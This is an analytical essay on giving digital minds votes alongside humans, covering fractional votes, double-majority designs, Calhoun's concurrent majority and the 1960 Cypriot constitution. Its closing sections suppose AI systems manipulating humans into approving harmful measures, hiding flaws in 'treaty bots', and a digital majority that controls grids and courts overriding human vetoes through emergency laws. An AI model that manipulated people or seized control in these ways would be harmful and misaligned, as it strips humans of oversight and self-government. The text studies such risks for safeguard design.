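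Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their voting power with them. If a mind made 99 copies, each of the hundred minds could have a hundredth of a vote, so copying would bring no extra influence. Under a stricter version, an original and all its copies would have one vote between them and would have to agree on how to cast it.

Giving all copies of a mind a single shared vote is a problem because copies grow apart. Schwitzgebel describes an AI scientist whose duplicate stays at home to raise a child and gradually acquires different memories, values and habits. After twenty years the two might disagree about most political questions and still share one vote. No sharp line separates a copy from a new mind either, so a manufacturer who could get only one vote for a million identical minds could make a million slightly different ones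 and ask for a vote for each.

Fractional votes could also reflect doubt about whether a system is a person. In Schwitzgebel's example, a system with a 15% chance of being a person might receive 15% of a vote. Seven such systems would outvote one human. If their numbers doubled every year, fractional votes would delay a digital majority by less than three years. If the systems were in fact persons, they would have only a small part of the political power they deserved.

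Schwitzgebel thinks "patchy rights" would be more workable, with full rights in some areas and none in others. He finds it easier to justify withholding certain rights, including voting and reproduction, because giving full votes to systems that can be easily copied could have huge and unpredictable consequences. He concedes that any systems that were in fact persons would then be second-class citizens. A human veto would be less restrictive on voting, since digital minds could still vote on every question.

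A constitution could instead put certain rights beyond the reach of any majority. This might require digital minds to give up very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving them 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Humans could still be far richer than they are today, because an economy of digital minds could produce so much. Guaranteed rights could also protect digital minds from humans, which a human veto cannot do. But such rights cover only the dangers that their drafters foresee, whereas a veto lets people respond to a threat that nobody expected.

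Rights of this kind would have to allow for public safety. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could recognise some future AI systems as persons with a right to continued existence and still let the authorities suspend dangerous ones. The authorities would save a suspended system's state so that they could restart it, and would have to review the suspension. If such systems also had votes, this power would need strict limits, because a government could use it to suspend systems that vote against it.

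A veto or a list of rights does little to protect a minority if the majority can ignore it. Rawls assumed that people have reason to cooperate because no one can dominate the rest, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this would remain true. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrusted each other could build one together, but the more capable side might hide a flaw in it that the other could not find. It would be safer for the weaker side to design the bot, if it could, and for the stronger side to inspect it. Treaty bots could enforce a tyranny as well as minority rights, so people would have to agree on fair terms before making those terms permanent.

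Humans and digital minds might also live under separate constitutions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether they should share one political order or deal with each other as two groups, like separate peoples under international law. With separate constitutions, neither could outvote the other on its internal affairs. But they would still draw on the same energy and raw materials, and would need a way to make decisions about them. If they decided by counting everyone's votes, the larger population would win, and if each side had to consent, both would have a veto.

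## Writing a double-majority rule for humans and digital minds

Any claim about how a double majority would work among humans and digital minds is inferred from how votes add up. Some evidence also comes from Cyprus, which in 1960 began to require separate majorities of two communities for certain laws.

The drafter's most important choice is whose majorities to count. Three designs show how much depends on it:

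- Two blocs: humans vote in one bloc and digital minds in another, and a measure needs a majority in each.
- Twenty-three units: humans have 12 units of equal weight and digital minds have 11. A measure needs a majority of all voters and a majority in at least 12 units.
- Shared territories: humans and digital minds in the same territory vote together, as everyone in a canton does. A measure needs a majority of all voters and a majority in at least 12 of 23 territories.

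To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are 8 billion humans, and every human and digital mind votes.

### Two blocs

With humans and digital minds as two blocs, just over half of the humans, about 4 billion people, can block any measure. That number stays the same as digital minds multiply, so it becomes a smaller share of the whole electorate.

| Digital minds | All voters | Human no votes needed to block, as a share of all voters | Largest yes share that can still fail |
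|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 billion | 25% | 75% |
| 80 billion | 88 billion | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 800 billion | 808 billion | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The share would fall below 9%, the theoretical minimum in Switzerland, once there were more than about 36 billion digital minds. If their number doubled every year, it would grow from 8 billion to 800 billion in less than seven years, and the share would fall from 25% to about 0.5%. A drafter who finds 25% acceptable therefore has to consider whether 0.5% would be too.

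This is a stronger veto than any canton has. A canton can stop an amendment only if enough others also vote no, but the human bloc could stop one alone, as a canton could if it held 11.5 cantonal votes. Where human opponents lived wouldn't matter either, since every human no vote would count towards the same total.

Digital minds would also have a veto. With 80 billion of them, just over 40 billion, or 45.5% of all voters, could block a measure. Any measure that wins a majority in both blocs also wins a majority overall, so a third count of the whole electorate would never change the result.

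### Twenty-three units

Holding 12 of 23 units gives humans only a weak veto. If all 11 digital units approve a measure, it needs just one human unit to reach a majority of 12, so humans can block it only if all 12 of their units refuse.

If the human units are equal in size, each has about 667 million voters. A measure that every digital mind supported could pass with the votes of just over half of one human unit, even if every other human voted no. That is about 333 million people, or 4.2% of humans.

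Opinion would rarely divide so neatly, but humans could also lose when it divides in much more ordinary ways. In the 2020 Swiss vote on responsible business, the yes share in Jura was 18 percentage points above the national share. If support in the most favourable human unit exceeded the human average by as much, a measure could pass with the support of about a third of humans.

Giving humans more units would help them only gradually, because blocking a measure always takes 12 refusals. If humans held 16 of the 23 units, three quarters of those units would have to refuse. A bare majority of the human units could block a measure only if humans held at least 22, which would leave digital minds with one or none.

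The rule would also have to specify who can create new units. If digital minds gained two new units, they would hold 13 of the 25, a majority, and humans would no longer have a veto through the units.

### Shared territories

The shared-territory design is the closest to the Swiss one. Every ballot counts towards both majorities, and nobody has to decide who is human. But the design protects territories rather than humans. If both populations were spread evenly, digital minds could outvote humans in every territory. Humans would be one voter in 11 with 80 billion digital minds, and one in 101 with 800 billion.

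Humans could keep a veto if they remained a majority in 12 territories and mostly agreed with one another. Whether they kept those majorities would depend on where digital minds registered, and digital minds could move very easily. Bostrom and Shulman think that a digital mind could be transferred from one computer to another without losing anything it has reason to care about in survival. If humans were spread evenly across the 23 territories, 4.2 billion digital minds could outnumber them in 12 by registering there, despite being only about a third of the electorate. The digital minds could then block a measure, although passing one would still require a majority of all voters.

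A long residence requirement would make this harder, but it would not deal with new territories. Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future people and resources to be in outer space, and they conclude that existing territorial arrangements offer no stable framework. If each new settlement received a vote, the side that built settlements fastest would control the territorial count. A sudden rise in registrations or settlements before a close vote would be a sign that one side was trying to swing that count.

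### Calhoun and Cyprus

Only the two-bloc design gives a majority of humans a dependable veto. It belongs to a tradition that counts majorities by group, while the Swiss rule counts them by place.

The best-known defender of that tradition was the American politician John C. Calhoun. In *A Disquisition on Government*, he started from the idea that people feel what affects them directly more strongly than what affects others. He concluded that whoever holds power will tend to abuse it, and he thought this applied equally to majorities. Elections make rulers answer to the majority but do not protect anyone from it.

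His main example was public money. Even if everyone pays the same tax, the government spends the proceeds on some people and not others, so one part of the community can enrich itself at another's expense through laws that look fair. He proposed requiring the consent of each interest that the government might harm, given "separately, through its own majority". He called this the concurrent majority, as opposed to the numerical majority of the whole population.

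Calhoun thought the members of an interest could trust its majority because they all had the same stake in what the government did. The University of Oregon's *Notes on John C. Calhoun, A Disquisition on Government* identify two assumptions in this argument, that each interest is uniform and that every citizen clearly belongs to one. Humans would not meet the first assumption. Someone who owns computers that digital minds rent would want very different laws from someone who competes with those minds for work. A bare majority of humans could join a majority of digital minds in passing a law that ruined the remaining humans, and the human veto would not help them.

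The theory's history is also a warning. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*, Calhoun consistently defended the slaveholding states, which were a minority. The people enslaved in those states had no vote, so the veto would have protected their owners' power over them.

Cyprus adopted separate majorities when it became independent from Britain in 1960. About 80% of its people were Greek Cypriots and 18% Turkish Cypriots. Under the constitution, which ICL's *Cyprus > Constitution* (1960) reproduces, the two communities elected their members of parliament separately, 35 for the Greek community and 15 for the Turkish one. Most laws needed a simple majority of the members voting. Tax laws, laws on municipalities and changes to the electoral law needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members voting.

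This was the two-bloc design, except that elected members voted instead of citizens and the requirement covered only certain subjects. Eight Turkish members could stop a bill that the other 42 members supported. The president, Archbishop Makarios, complained about this in a memorandum of 30 November 1963, part of which appears in *Point 5 of November 30 1963 proposal* (2011). He added that if only three Turkish members voted, two of them could defeat a bill. A minimum turnout in each bloc would prevent that, but it would also let a group block a measure by not voting.

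The Turkish members vetoed tax bills, and at one point the state had no tax legislation for several months. According to the memorandum, Cyprus ended up with three income tax systems. Parliament taxed people who were not citizens, and each community's chamber taxed that community's members. Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown* reports that the vetoes seriously limited government revenue.

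Makarios proposed 13 amendments, one of which would have abolished the separate majorities. The Turkish Cypriots saw them as an attempt to reduce their power. Fighting broke out on 21 December 1963, and the Turkish Cypriots withdrew from the republic, according to the Cyprus Mail. Calhoun, by contrast, had predicted that mutual vetoes would spread "kind feelings" between factions, as quoted in Rice (1991), *John C. Calhoun*.

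The breakdown had other causes besides separate majorities. Plaza (1965), in *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General*, recounts that Greek Cypriots had rebelled against Britain to unite with Greece, and that Turkish Cypriot leaders had responded by demanding partition. Greece and Turkey had agreed on the foundations of the constitution before either community accepted it. Turkish Cypriots also maintained that Greek Cypriots had never tried to apply it in good faith. Such a conflict would have strained any constitution, so Cyprus shows in detail what each side can do with separate majorities but not that they always fail.

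### Who counts as human

Separate blocs require a register of who belongs to which. The Cypriot constitution assigned citizens to the Greek or Turkish community by a mix of origin, language, culture and religion. Citizens who fitted neither community had three months to choose one. A married woman belonged to her husband's community, and citizens who wanted to change communities needed the approval of the one they were joining.

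Tests of this kind would give conflicting results for an emulation of a human brain, which would be human by memory and culture but not by body. Bostrom and Shulman think that becoming an emulation could count as survival, much like waking from a coma. If the register admitted only biological humans, a person could survive the change but lose their place in the human bloc.

If the register admitted emulations, people could enlarge the human bloc by copying them. Suppose 40% of 8 billion biological humans supported a measure. Just over 1.6 billion emulations voting yes would then give it a majority in the human bloc. If there were 80 billion digital minds, those emulations would be about 2% of them.

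The drafter could make each former human and all their copies share one place in the bloc. The drafter could also adopt the Cypriot requirement that the receiving group approve each transfer, which would prevent a mass entry of copies but would also let humans exclude people with a good claim to belong. Signs of a poor definition would include growth in the human register that births did not explain, which would suggest that it was too loose, and a series of lawsuits from people who had lost their human vote, which would suggest that it was too strict.

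### What the veto covers

In Switzerland the double majority applies mainly to constitutional amendments. If a human veto had the same scope, digital minds could use ordinary laws to do much of what humans fear. They could raise taxes on land, cut pensions or reserve most of the electricity supply for computers. None of these laws would have to mention humans, so Calhoun's point about public money applies. The veto's scope would be too narrow if the most disputed decisions were all ordinary laws.

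Extending the veto to ordinary laws and budgets would close that gap, but it would let each side block laws it did not object to in order to obtain something else. Makarios said that the Turkish members had no objection to the tax bills themselves and had blocked them over unrelated matters. *The Constitution*, from the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the refusal as a protest that other parts of the constitution had not taken effect. The two accounts disagree about who was to blame, but in both, the Turkish members blocked the tax bills to apply pressure.

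Humans could similarly refuse every budget until digital minds accepted limits on copying, and digital minds could refuse to fund hospitals until humans gave them property rights. Repeated vetoes of measures that nobody had specifically objected to would be evidence of such bargaining, as would improvised substitutes for the vetoed measures, like the three Cypriot tax systems.

A drafter could reduce the danger by deciding in advance what happens if the blocs disagree. The Cypriot constitution let parliament authorise essential spending without a budget, but only for two months in total. A rule could instead keep last year's taxes and spending in force until both blocs approve new ones. This would remove the threat of a shutdown, but it would also favour whichever side preferred last year's budget, almost certainly the humans if the digital population had doubled since then.

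A middle course would apply the veto to constitutional amendments and a short list of other subjects, such as voting rights, citizenship and a minimum human share of energy and land. This would leave fewer opportunities for pressure than a veto over every law, but somebody would have to decide whether a particular law fell under one of the listed subjects.

### Who decides what it covers

In Switzerland, parliament decides which measures need a cantonal majority, and the Council of States can defend the cantons' veto. In a single chamber with seats in proportion to population, digital minds would have 91% of the seats if there were 80 billion of them. They could avoid the human veto by classifying every measure as an ordinary law. If human representatives made the decision instead, they could claim that every measure affected humans and needed human consent.

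A court is the obvious alternative, but it could settle only some disputes. The Cypriot constitution created one with a Greek judge, a Turkish judge and a neutral president, and Plaza observed that it could resolve problems of interpretation but not political differences. For example, a court can decide whether a charge on electricity is a tax, but it cannot make two groups agree on the rate.

Humans and digital minds would also find it harder to choose a neutral president, because any judge would be one or the other. The rule could require both blocs to approve each appointment, but then either could leave the post empty. The rule would also need to specify whether the veto applied when the court was tied or incomplete. Either default would favor one side and give it a reason to keep the court from working.

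Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems could act as neutral arbitrators in disputes about facts if people could verify that the systems were honest and objective. They expect this verification to be difficult, even for experts. A trusted system could estimate how much a law would reduce human incomes, but it couldn't decide how large a loss should trigger the veto.

The constitution could require a human vote on any proposal that would reduce the energy available to humans by a set amount, such as 5%. Digital minds could then pass a series of 4% reductions without one, so the limit would have to apply to their combined effect over several years. If proposals repeatedly fell just short of the limit, their drafters would probably be trying to avoid a human vote.

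### Letting large majorities override the veto

Some Swiss reformers would let a large popular majority override the cantons. If a rule for humans and digital minds set that majority at a fixed percentage of all votes, growth in the digital population would soon leave humans with no protection. With 8 billion humans and a threshold of a fraction *t* of all votes, digital minds could reach the threshold without a single human vote once they numbered 8*t*/(1 − *t*) billion.

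| Share of all votes needed to override | Digital minds who could reach it alone |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9.8 billion |
| Two thirds | 16 billion |
| 75% | 24 billion |
| 90% | 72 billion |
| 99% | 792 billion |

An override therefore has to require some human support. For example, a measure could pass with two thirds of the digital bloc and 40% of the human bloc. To block a measure with that much digital support, more than 60% of humans would have to oppose it, instead of just over half. Digital minds would still need the support of 3.2 billion people, no matter how many digital minds there were.

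A veto could also delay a measure instead of stopping it permanently. The Cypriot constitution had both kinds. The president and vice-president could each send any law back to parliament, which could pass it again. In foreign affairs, defence and security, each also had a final veto. *President Makarios 1963 proposals* (2010) distinguishes the two and argues against the final veto, which the vice-president had used to stop a plan for an army of mixed Greek and Turkish units.

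A delaying veto would suit decisions that a later vote could reverse, such as a tax rate. It would be a poor safeguard against a law that took away humans' votes, because digital minds would only have to wait out the delay. Even so, a short delay could feel very long to minds that ran much faster than human brains.

### Changing the rule itself

If a majority of all voters can change the rule, digital minds can abolish the human veto as soon as they outnumber humans. Requiring both blocs to agree to any change lets humans keep the veto forever, even when they are 1% of the electorate.

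The Cypriot constitution went further by barring changes to its basic articles, even if both communities wanted them, and requiring the support of two thirds of the members from each community for any other amendment. It also fixed the Turkish share of the seats at 30%, "independent of any statistical data". When Makarios wanted each community's share of public jobs to be closer to its share of the population, Turkish Cypriots saw this as an attack on their status as one of two founding communities.

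An expiry date does not avoid the problem, because the default decides the outcome whenever the blocs disagree. Digital minds alone can end a veto that lapses unless both blocs renew it, and humans alone can keep one that continues unless both blocs repeal it. The Cypriot constitution required the president and vice-president to reconsider the separate Greek and Turkish municipalities within four years, but the clause set no default in case they disagreed. The two could not even agree on the municipal boundaries.

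The drafter could instead have the share of humans needed to block a measure rise gradually, perhaps from 50% to 60% over several decades, unless both blocs chose a different timetable. Neither side could then get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate. The timetable would still depend on guesses about how fast the digital population would grow and how much protection humans would need.

If the veto were preserving an unfair starting point, one bloc would probably cast nearly all the vetoes, and the measures it blocked would keep returning to the ballot with larger majorities in the other bloc.

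### Persuading half of a bloc

The human veto would also fail if powerful AI systems persuaded a bare majority of humans to approve a harmful measure. If 45% of humans already supported a measure, its backers would need to persuade another 400 million. With 23 units, they would need to persuade only 33 million people in a single human unit with the same level of support.

The digital bloc might be even easier to manipulate. According to Bostrom and Shulman, someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them until an attack worked, then use it on every other copy. If a few widely copied minds made up most of the digital bloc, its majority could change quickly.

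The safeguards they suggest include limits on people's exposure to very persuasive systems and "guardian AIs" that would stand between a person and such a system. The drafter could also require two votes a year apart before any irreversible measure took effect. The delay would help against a short campaign but not against years of steady influence. A sudden swing without new information would be suspicious, particularly if it was largest among people who relied on the same AI system.

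### When the majority stops obeying

After the fighting began in Cyprus, the government and parliament carried on without the Turkish Cypriots. Plaza lists conscription, a tax system and unified municipalities among the matters on which they acted without the Turkish Cypriot participation the constitution required. The Turkish Cypriot seats have been empty since 1963, according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*. The 1960 constitution required two thirds of the members from each community to approve any change in the number of seats. The number nevertheless rose from 50 to 80 in 1985, with 24 set aside for Turkish Cypriots.

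The legal justification is in the preamble to a later amendment, which Legislationline reproduces. The preamble attributes the Turkish Cypriots' absence to the Turkish occupation and relies on a "law of necessity" that lets parliament amend the constitution without them, though it still treats the fundamental articles as unchangeable. The protections for Turkish Cypriots therefore remained in the text, but the majority governed as if many of those protections did not apply.

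A digital majority could do the same to humans, especially if it ran the power grid, the payment systems and the courts. The temptation would grow with its numbers, since obeying the veto could mean giving up a measure that 99.5% of voters wanted. The majority would probably not refuse openly at first, so an early sign would be emergency laws passed without a human vote, particularly if the authorities kept extending them and the courts accepted them as necessary.

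Ordinary punishments might not prevent this. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of punishment has little effect on minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest that the law might have to target the group's goals or its creators. They also recommend that several parties share control of any autonomous AI police or military force. If humans were one of those parties, they could refuse to let the force carry out a law passed without their consent. But digital minds could also refuse, and a disagreement might then prevent the two sides from using the force in an emergency.
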